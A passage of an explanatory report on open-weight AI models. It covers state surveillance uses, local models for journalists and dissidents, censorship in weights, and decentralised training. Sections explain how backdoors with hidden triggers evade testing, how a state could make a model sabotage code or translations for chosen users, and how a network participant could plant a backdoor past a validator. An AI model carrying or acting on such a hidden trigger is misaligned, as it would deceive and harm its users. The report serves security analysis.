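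Running the model themselves did hide their work from Meta. The provider of a hosted model could have detected it, though providers do not always detect misuse early. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic found state-linked organisations, government contractors and spyware vendors had used Claude to build and run surveillance between January and July 2026, some of it against dissidents abroad. Anthropic says it disrupted these operations. They show that people working for a state can use a closed model for some surveillance work before its provider stops them.

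### DeepSeek in police stations, courts and prisons

After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Chinese agencies began announcing that they had adopted it. Ryan and colleagues collected examples from state media, official posts and procurement records. They also found earlier systems that did similar work.

| Agency | Announced use of DeepSeek | Existing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou city government | Processing data in its "City Brain", which combines feeds from across the city | In 2020 the police version matched a man in the street to a fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes |
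| Weiyuan County police, Gansu | Analysing suspects' movements and vehicles | Chinese police had combined face recognition, phone trackers and databases since the 2010s |
| Shanghai prosecutors | Part of a system that reviews evidence and recommends sentences | They had been training their own models since 2023, on more than 200,000 legal documents |
| Fujian prison administration | Linking prisoners' communications, family background and risk reports to predict behaviour | A private vendor sells software that scores how dangerous a prisoner is |

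Officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, and Ryan and colleagues, whose study HRF funded, warn that some of these capabilities may be little more than marketing. Cheung and Lau (2025) report in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that most police applications were still pilots and that officers mainly used DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

Even if every announcement is accurate, the table gives little reason to think that these agencies needed open weights. They could already track and score people. A language model may make the results easier to combine and search, which could still matter a lot to someone the police are looking for. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the new threats in the Chinese justice system are "of a greater degree, not type".

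DeepSeek is also a Chinese company, so it would have struggled to refuse the Chinese police even if it had kept R1 closed. Publishing the weights probably made more difference to how quickly and cheaply small offices could adopt the model. Police in Weiyuan, a county in one of China's poorer provinces, were describing their DeepSeek platform by the end of February, less than six weeks after the release, and did not have to negotiate with DeepSeek first. They still needed machines to run it on, and the Jamestown Foundation notes that a shortage of computing power was slowing the use of AI in government services across much of the country.

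The published models are not good enough for some kinds of surveillance. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models could not effectively monitor public opinion in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which offer companies little profit. The Chinese government is therefore paying for specialised models to monitor text, audio and video in these languages. It may soon have more use for them, because a law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in mid-2026 forbids parents from teaching children ideas "not conducive to" that unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce rules this broad. Developers might save money by starting from an open-weight model, but a state willing to pay for the training could do without one.

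### A refusal that did not stop a campaign

One Chinese case comes close to testing directly what a provider's refusal achieves. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right links. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

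OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) does not establish how the staff proceeded after ChatGPT refused to help. They may have run a model on their own machines, used another company's service or written the plan themselves. OpenAI found one of the campaign's hashtags on several platforms, along with videos that had at most four views. Showing that an open-weight model let the staff get around the refusal would require records of which model they used next and some evidence that they could not have managed without it.

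The user's other reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government. According to these reports, 300 people worked on it in one province, where teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and the image-recognition model YOLOv8. Operators had reportedly spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, impersonated American immigration officials and filed thousands of false complaints to get a critic's account restricted. OpenAI could not confirm which models they had used, but it found online activity that matched several of the tactics. AI could speed up the writing and translation, but much of the work depended on staff and fake accounts. The Jie hoax dates from August 2023, well before either language model existed.

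Chinese operators still use hosted models. Although earlier reports had stressed local Chinese models, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups that used ChatGPT. OpenAI did not know why they used it. One group asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect it.

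OpenAI learned about the local models only because a user pasted reports about them into ChatGPT. It cannot see the work of an office that uses only local models, so OpenAI's own reports probably undercount the use of open weights. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise abuses involving their models.

### What the Chinese military has asked for

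Reuters reviewed Chinese military tenders from 2025 and found a dozen that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that named Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Cheung and Lau counted dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one unit's request for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information and analyse flight paths. It also describes a tender for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions and another for a model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.

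A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, and Reuters could not establish that all the products in the tenders existed. The state arms company Norinco unveiled a military vehicle, the P60, that it said ran on DeepSeek. Researchers at a university in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this claim.

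An army has good reasons to want its own copy of a model. Enemy jamming can cut a drone's connection, and people working on a secret network cannot send questions to a public website. Military researchers also praise DeepSeek for running on less advanced Chinese chips. But a company can also install a closed model on an army's machines, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon.

The Chinese army would probably struggle to build an equally good model by itself. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. However, a US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. If the allegation is true, the army could have got the model even if DeepSeek had not published it. Some Chinese military analysts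 consider openness a weakness, because an enemy can study the same code and look for ways to manipulate it.

### Research on AI and autocracy

None of these cases measures whether AI helps a government to suppress dissent. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman tried to measure this for facial recognition. They compared 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras.

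It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places that buy more surveillance may have more unrest to begin with. The economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than elsewhere. This is indirect evidence, since those places could differ in other ways, but it suggests that the technology discouraged protest. Suppliers also produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning a contract.

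The Chinese authorities achieved this with commercial facial recognition, before today's open-weight language models existed. In Xinjiang, police used a platform that combined cameras, wifi data and checkpoint records to flag people as risky. Other governments have also built extensive surveillance on older technology. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes India's Central Monitoring System, which lets the government tap communications without going through the phone companies, and Russia's SORM system, which helps the authorities find and suppress opposition posts within minutes.

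That platform is a useful comparison for the Uyghur-tracking proposal in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The proposed system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" Uyghurs travelled. OpenAI does not know whether anyone built it. Matching names in two databases is an old computing task, and the government already had the harder part, access to the records. HRF describes another collection of records, an unsecured police database apparently built for officials in the Chinese city of Zhangjiakou. It held nearly 12,000 entries on foreigners and others, including journalists who had never been there, and combined passport details, financial data and facial recognition.

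Censorship depends more on understanding language. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of this work in China, scanning posts and deleting banned ones within seconds. Yet more than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still needed people to recognise satire, coded speech and changes in what was politically sensitive. Tencent and Baidu sell censorship tools to smaller companies, and Baidu's tools run on its own Ernie models. A better open-weight model might let more companies replace their human censors, but the large suppliers have their own models.

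A government can also influence an open-weight model it never runs. Under a Chinese standard issued in 2025, companies offering AI services must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". They must also test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. If a company then publishes the weights, foreign users get a model shaped by these rules.

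### The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026

Democratic governments also want to run models on their own machines. On 1 May 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, Nvidia and Reflection AI. Reflection AI is a start-up that makes open-weight models, and Nvidia also publishes them. The agreements cover the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026).

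The Pentagon said it would put the companies' systems to "lawful operational use", a phrase that closely resembles the "all lawful uses" that Anthropic had refused to accept. Martin reports no list of forbidden uses, and does not say which models Nvidia and Reflection would supply or whether any of the companies could object to how the Pentagon used them.

If a model runs on the Pentagon's own servers, its maker cannot see requests in time to refuse them. Anthropic could not do so with Claude. Nor can the maker switch off a copy that runs without connecting to the maker's systems. It could still end technical support, withhold a later model, or go to court if it discovered a breach of contract. These threats are weaker when the weights are public, because the Pentagon could hire another contractor to maintain and retrain the model and could download the next version like anyone else. With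 Claude, it depended on Anthropic for a newer version.

For now, the Pentagon probably does not need open-weight models for work that Anthropic would refuse, because OpenAI, Google and others have agreed to supply it. Open-weight models would matter more if those companies later set limits of their own.

When an agency uses a model without an outside host, fewer people can notice abuse. Barez and colleagues cite a Dutch system that secretly scored people for welfare fraud and an American one that scored air travellers. They write that legislators in both countries learned of the systems only after leaks. A hosting company's employees might notice such a system and object, as Google and OpenAI staff did when they backed Anthropic in court. If an agency runs a downloaded model itself, a leak has to come from its own staff or contractors.

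## What a person gains from running a model at home

A government agency can usually buy the machines to run a model it downloads, but a person at home has to pick one that fits the computer she owns. Tan and colleagues called open weights "inert" without costly chips and engineers, so they would expect most of the benefit to go to organisations with servers. Whether they are right depends largely on how good a model can fit into a home computer's memory.

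### What fits in memory

Anyone can work out how much memory a model's weights take up:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for published models, but 15 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits easily on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory, which the research group Epoch AI priced at under $2,500 in August 2025. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits. Holding it would take 44 of these cards, or about $110,000 at that price.

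Storing a model's weights at 4 bits means rounding each one to one of 16 values. The software usually sets the scale of those values separately for each small group of weights, which preserves much of the detail. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) puts the usual loss at 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score on which the best laptop models reached 47 in May 2026. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, antirez compressed most of the 284 billion parameters to about 2 bits each and kept the most sensitive parts at 8 bits, which reduced the model to 81 GB. It fits on the largest MacBook Pro, which has 128 GB of memory, but not on an ordinary laptop.

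Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Stanley explains it with the unfinished sentence "That movie was really". A large model has learned to give "amazing" a 30 per cent probability of coming next, "terrible" 28 per cent and "disappointing" 3 per cent. The small model trains on all these probabilities instead of working them out from vast amounts of text. TinyBERT, an early example, was 7.5 times smaller than the model it learned from but performed more than 96 per cent as well. When DeepSeek published R1, which was far too large for a home computer, it also published small Llama and Qwen models that it had fine-tuned on R1's answers.

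These methods and better training have improved home models quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that could run on a 128 GB MacBook Pro at different dates. In May 2024 it was Llama 3 70B, which scored 10 on the index. Two years later Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and took up 15 GB. The article describes the overall rise, from 10 to 47, as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a model that scores twice as high on a set of tests is not necessarily twice as intelligent. The scores also come from uncompressed models on company servers. *The LLM Time Machine* tested models on the laptop itself and found a similar trend. Between September 2024 and April 2026, the size of the best local model fell from 72 billion parameters to 27 billion, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 71 to 86.

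A journalist's computer also needs memory for the text she is working on. Once the document and conversation together pass about 10,000 tokens, roughly 7,500 English words, a recent MacBook Pro produces answers 30 to 50 per cent more slowly. She can still summarise a long leaked contract, but she may have to wait longer or give the model a few pages at a time.

### How far behind home models are

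The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, but most are too large for a home computer. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Mozilla all express the gap as the time since a closed model first did equally well.

| What they compared | Measured by | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
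| Amazon Ergo, the best American one | Raschka | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, general ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight models, long tasks | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Best open-weight models, hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Models that fit on one gaming card | Epoch AI | August 2025 | 6–12 months |

Raschka uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind and DeepSeek R1 130 days behind.

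A lag in days does not show how much worse a model is. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government with access to unreleased models could therefore have a longer lead over the journalist than the table shows.

On Epoch's general index, the gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points over the first months of 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are imprecise. In April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a likely range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a likely range of 155 to 166.

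Mozilla used data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take people. For closed models, that length has been doubling about every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. When the best closed model can manage a twelve-hour task, the best open-weight one can manage about seven hours. That difference may never matter to someone translating letters, but it could if she wanted the model to work through an archive overnight.

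The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, found that the gap peaked at almost ten months around the end of 2024 and had fallen to 3.4 months by mid-2026. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, argues against using one set of benchmarks for every period. An old test may be so easy that all current models do well on it, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

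Epoch's figure for models that fit on one gaming card is the most useful for people at home, but it is more than a year old. Epoch warned that the real gap might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Its May 2026 data allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would fit on the card at 4 bits, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. The hosted Qwen model may differ from the downloadable one, and the margins of error are several points wide, but the gap of about ten months falls within Epoch's earlier range.

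In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that within about 18 months a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026. Osman's company works on local AI, so he stands to gain if people believe this. Even if he is right, the best closed models will have improved by then.

A year-old model may still be good enough. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared more than 20 local models with frontier models on a million real chat and reasoning questions, and found the small ones competitive on many tasks. Each test was a single question and answer, so the result is weaker evidence about long projects. Very small models can also do well at narrow jobs. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) fine-tuned compact models to extract relationships from text, such as who works for whom, and found that they could rival frontier models that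 had received no examples. One of them takes up less than 0.3 GB and does an extraction in about an eighth of a second on an ordinary processor. A reporter could use such a model to search thousands of company records for hidden owners, if she or a colleague could prepare the training examples.

### What a local model protects against

The clearest gain is that no provider can log the user's questions. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives the example of lawyers, who risk a security breach if they paste a client's papers into a hosted chatbot and may even lose the legal privilege that protects those papers in court.

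*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* cautions that running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, because the software may keep logs, the disk may not be secure, and the software may send reports back to its maker, which is called telemetry. The program she uses to talk to the model may save every conversation on her disk. If police seize an unencrypted laptop, they may find both the leaked document and everything she asked about it. HRF recommends several programs for running models on phones and computers, but notes that users cannot inspect the code of one of them, Locally AI, to check its privacy protections. Keeping the computer permanently offline stops telemetry but does not protect her files if police seize it.

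A local model also protects its user from a provider cutting off access or silently changing the model. But local software can cause similar trouble. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run their own models, and found users complaining that new versions of the programs that run models did not work with older model files. Someone preparing for a cut-off should therefore keep a copy of the program as well as the weights.

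A model downloaded beforehand keeps working during an internet shutdown. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model on the phone, without a signal. A reporter could translate an interview the same way, but she could not look up recent events or send the translation to her editor until the connection came back.

Running a model at home does not protect the journalist if someone has already broken into her computer, since the intruder can read her files whatever model she uses. Open-weight models may make such attacks cheaper. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so the journalist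 could not have protected herself by updating promptly. Epoch produced attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, which a police force could easily afford.

A local model does not hide the rest of her online activity either. Her internet provider can see that she connected to Hugging Face and downloaded 15 GB, although encryption normally hides which file she chose. Her phone still connects to nearby masts, and her sources may still write to her by ordinary email. HRF warns activists not to trust anything sensitive to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. If an activist sends an agent instructions through Telegram, for example, Telegram may be able to read them even though the model runs on her own computer.

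A person whose local model is too weak for a task can wait for a better one, do the work herself, or use a hosted service that encrypts her conversations. If she sends the difficult part to an ordinary chatbot, as Buterin did with his cryptography problem, the provider can log it. The loss of privacy is small if that part is a piece of code, but serious if it is the document she wants to keep secret.

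### What the developer built into the file

Downloading a model removes any filters the provider placed around it, but not what the developer trained into the weights. If a website deletes answers about Tiananmen after the model writes them, a local copy will show those answers. But if the developer trained the model to refuse the question, the local copy will probably refuse too.

Perplexity tried to remove this kind of training from DeepSeek R1 in an altered version called R1 1776. The full version still has 671 billion parameters and needs about 336 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so the journalist would have to use it on somebody else's machine. She could look for a smaller model that someone else had altered, or fine-tune one herself. Sokhansanj notes that free software and fairly cheap rented computers make fine-tuning possible, though the journalist would also need to know which answers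 to correct.

Refusals are the easiest form of censorship to notice, but a model may also answer fluently and give only the government's account. The members of r/LocalLLaMA who praised "uncensored" models mostly wanted to avoid companies' safety filters so they could generate horror stories or erotic role-play. A model without those filters might describe a murder in detail and still repeat a false account of a protest.

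Distillation could spread the problem to models from other countries. An American model trained on a Chinese model's answers may learn the Chinese model's account of political events along with its mathematics. The small Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers combine American and Chinese training, so a model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict its answers.

Western models carry political assumptions too. Provos complains that American laboratories train their models to treat opposing political positions as equally acceptable whatever the facts, which he thinks works badly in other countries. He found he could correct this in Google's models by instructing them to base political judgements on the positions of independent international bodies. Users can give a local model similar instructions, and nobody else can quietly change them later.

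Comparing answers from several models catches less censorship if they all learned from the same source, and developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for users to check whether they did. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data information that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

A backdoor is harder to find because it stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. An inspector cannot read the weights as a list of rules, and testing every possible trigger is impractical. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, which would take about three million years to test at a million per second. An inspector might find the trigger by chance or find a clue inside the model, but a model that passes thousands of ordinary tests could still have a backdoor.

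Provos describes an older case of conditional sabotage in conventional software. In 2005, attackers used a program called fast16 to alter the results of high-explosive simulations. It interfered only when the simulated material reached a density of about 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when compressed in a nuclear device. Researchers think the target was a nuclear weapons programme, most likely Iran's. All other simulations would have given correct results, so ordinary checks would not have revealed the sabotage.

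A state could similarly make a language model write insecure code for certain users or mistranslate documents that mention a particular person. On a permanently offline computer, such a backdoor could mislead the journalist but not send her documents to anyone. If she lets an agent use the model to browse the web, send messages and run programs, the backdoor could do both. Checking a few important passages against the original document is a good precaution and would also catch ordinary mistakes.

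She also has to trust whoever gave her the file. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA expected that if governments drove models off sites such as Hugging Face, people would get them from less secure sources. People can check that their copies are unaltered if the developer publishes a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but a match doesn't show that the developer was honest.

### Who runs models at home

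Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and more than 730,000 comments from r/LocalLLaMA from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to group these by topic, then closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments. Members said they wanted reliability, privacy, freedom from companies' filters and the chance to experiment. One used a model in therapy work and needed to keep patients' information private. Another objected to sending data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data".

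These reasons concern companies more than governments, although some members feared that politicians would use safety rules to centralise control of AI. Some also thought that publishing weights made laws against AI pointless, because nobody could enforce them once copies had spread. They saw little reason to worry about misuse, arguing that bad actors would exist whether or not models were available.

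Cost encouraged some members to run models at home and discouraged others. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 for the cheapest hosted service. That $20 doesn't include the price of the machine. Another estimated that a computer with Apple's M4 chip would have to run constantly at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models. A person who asks a few questions a day is unlikely to save money by buying expensive hardware, so privacy or independence has to be worth the extra cost to her.

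Members also complained that local models were difficult to install and generally weaker than closed ones, particularly in languages other than English. The language problem could be serious for dissidents. DeepSeek's weakness in Uyghur and Tibetan, which limits its use for surveillance, would also make it a poor assistant for activists who write in those languages. Communities can sometimes build what they need. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that is developing speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the people who provided them.

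The study's data end ten days after DeepSeek released R1, so they don't cover the large improvement in home models since then. The forum also attracts enthusiasts willing to discuss their computers in public. Someone hiding from the police has good reason not to, and may not be able to reach Reddit safely.

Organisations' use of local models is better documented than individuals' use. Journalists on NRK's court-verdict project avoided hosted models, but NRK is a national broadcaster with technical staff. Sokhansanj cites medical researchers who used local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports. HRF's guide is written for dissidents, and the group co-sponsors events at which activists lead teams of engineers building new tools. But the guide does not report how many activists have followed its advice to run models locally, or whether doing so has kept any of them safe. Download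 counts don't show this either, because they don't distinguish activists from other users. A confidential survey of activists and reporters, repeated after some of them had faced a raid or a shutdown, would be much better evidence.

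## Decentralised training and the controls governments still hold

A journalist can keep the open-weight models she has already downloaded, but for new ones she depends on companies that a government can give orders to. Supporters of decentralised training want many people to train a model together, so that a government has no single company to stop. Several groups have now trained models this way. The best of these models is roughly as capable as one Meta published in 2023, and the networks still depend on a few companies or machine operators that a government could give orders to.

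### Training one model in many places

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each based on one batch of text. In a data centre, thousands of chips share the work and exchange their adjustments after every step, over cables that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Home connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical upload speed at 60 megabits per second and calculates that, at that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take 5,000 years if the computers exchanged all their adjustments after every step.

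*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for distant computers to train a model together while exchanging much less data. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text. It trains alone for up to several hundred steps, then sends the other sites the change in each weight. The sites average these changes, add the average to the starting weights, and all begin the next round from the result. If a weight starts at 0.50 and three sites move it to 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, the average change is 0.04, so all three continue from 0.54. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. With eight sites, it performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

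The time an exchange takes depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection:

time to send = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed

A model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes (16 bits) each takes up 20 GB. Sending that at 100 megabits per second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange weight updates after each one, they spend more than 99 per cent of their time waiting. If they exchange updates only every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then send for 1,600, which adds about a third to the computing time. Compressing the updates to 4 bits per weight cuts the extra time to 8 per cent of the computing time.

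Sites can compress their changes much further. In the run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needed 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed at 32 bits per value. Each site added most of the unsent amounts to its next round of changes, so small but steady changes were eventually sent. At this rate, one site's upload each round for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 GB.

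Spreading training across many sites still makes it less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to training the model with 1.5 times less computing. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

### The largest runs so far

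Lidin and colleagues compared their model with two earlier decentralised ones and with models trained in data centres. The operation counts in the table are estimates based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token of training text. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Where it trained | Operations | MMLU |
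|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 approved sites | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved sites | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Sites that joined without approval | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

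Consilience, which was still being trained, did no better than guessing on this test. Covenant-72B did slightly better than Llama 2 70B after training on about half as much text, though it did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models learned from different data. The comparison still shows that a model trained over ordinary internet connections can be about as good as a data-centre model of similar size. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and much smaller models that run on a laptop have since overtaken it.

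In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth as much computing power as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. INTELLECT-1 would score around 98 on Epoch's general index, compared with 151.6 for the open-weight Kimi K2.6 in April 2026.

Decentralised runs have been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the trends will continue, because organisers would have to find enough machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins for medical research and at its peak could have trained a model like GPT-4 in about 100 days. The computers behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a frontier run, but their owners expect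 to make money. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably will not reach the frontier this decade.

Each site that helped train Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model, which took at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Other networks split the model up so that people with ordinary graphics cards can join. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, into seven consecutive parts and gave each machine one part. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For the same computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as a data centre would have. But by the same rule of thumb, the run used only about a twentieth as much computing as training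 Covenant-72B did.

A network can also improve a model that somebody else has published. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect trained Alibaba's QwQ-32B further on worked answers generated by more than 800 machines. This suits slow connections because each machine can generate answers for a long time before it needs to communicate. But the network still needs a company to publish a strong model first. Prime Intellect also trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

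### Who checks and controls the networks

A network open to strangers needs some defence against useless or harmful changes to the model. In Covenant-72B's system, called Gauntlet, a computer called the validator scores the changes that participants submit. It measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after applying one participant's change. It also tests the change on text it assigned to that participant and on other text. If the model improves more on the unassigned text, the participant may have copied someone else's work and receives a negative score. Before merging the best submissions, the system scales down unusually large changes so that no one participant can dominate the result.

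These checks should catch people who want rewards without doing the work. They are a weaker defence against an intelligence agency that does the work but adds a backdoor, because a single change can both improve the model's predictions and plant a hidden behaviour. The agency would not have to break into the network to try this, since anyone with the hardware may join.

The validator also has a lot of power because it selects whose changes go into the model each round. Participants exchange those changes through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and coordinate through a blockchain called Bittensor. Covenant AI's team chose the training text, extended the schedule when participation fell, and changed a key setting when progress stalled. An order to Cloudflare might only have delayed the run while the participants moved their files, but an order to Covenant AI could probably have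 stopped it. Neither order would have worked once the team had published the weights under a permissive licence.

In the network Avraham and colleagues describe, a single program, the Authorizer, admits every machine and assigns it to a part of the model. Pluralis, the company behind the project, hosts the services that monitor the run and save copies of the weights. Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the network, but a government could learn a good deal about the participants from Pluralis, or have the company turn some of them away. The claim that nobody can stop such training would be more convincing if a network completed a large run after its organisers had been forced to withdraw.

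Pluralis also wants to prevent any participant from holding the complete model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops a way for a network to train and run a model that nobody can copy out of it. Contributors could then charge for its use, which might pay for bigger training runs. Police who seized one machine would get only a fragment. But the journalist would give up the main protection that open weights offer. She couldn't download the model, so she would lose access if the network closed or refused her.

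### Sharing a model too large for one computer

People can also pool computers to run a finished model. A large group might own enough gaming graphics cards to hold Kimi K3. Each machine holds some of the model's layers, runs them and passes the result to the next machine.

The main practical problem is delay. A model normally produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every machine. If each trip adds 0.15 seconds, a 500-token answer takes 75 seconds longer. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by producing a whole sequence in each pass. Its tests used three machines on the public internet and reached the size of a 75.8-billion-parameter model. Kimi K3 is about 37 times larger, and models have to be designed for this method, so K3 can't easily be shared between machines this way.

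Running a model on other people's machines also exposes what its users type. If one machine runs the whole model, its owner can read the text, just as a company hosting the model can. If the model is split across several machines, the one with the first layers receives either the text or a code for each token, and the others receive long lists of numbers calculated from the text. Encrypting the connections protects this data from eavesdroppers, but each machine has to decrypt the data it works on.

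Even the lists of numbers may reveal the text. If the weights are public, the owner of a machine running middle layers can get the earlier layers and test guesses against the numbers received. Language models process text in order, so an attacker can guess one token at a time. Covenant-72B has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, so a 1,000-token note takes at most about 262 million guesses. Police with a few data-centre chips could make that many, though compression or added noise would make matches harder to recognise.

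A journalist who used such a network would be trusting several strangers instead of one company. A government could not get everyone's questions from a single provider, but it could set up machines in the network and read whatever passed through them. Confidential computing might reduce this risk. For a sensitive document, she would be safer running a weaker model on her own laptop.

### Where a state can still intervene

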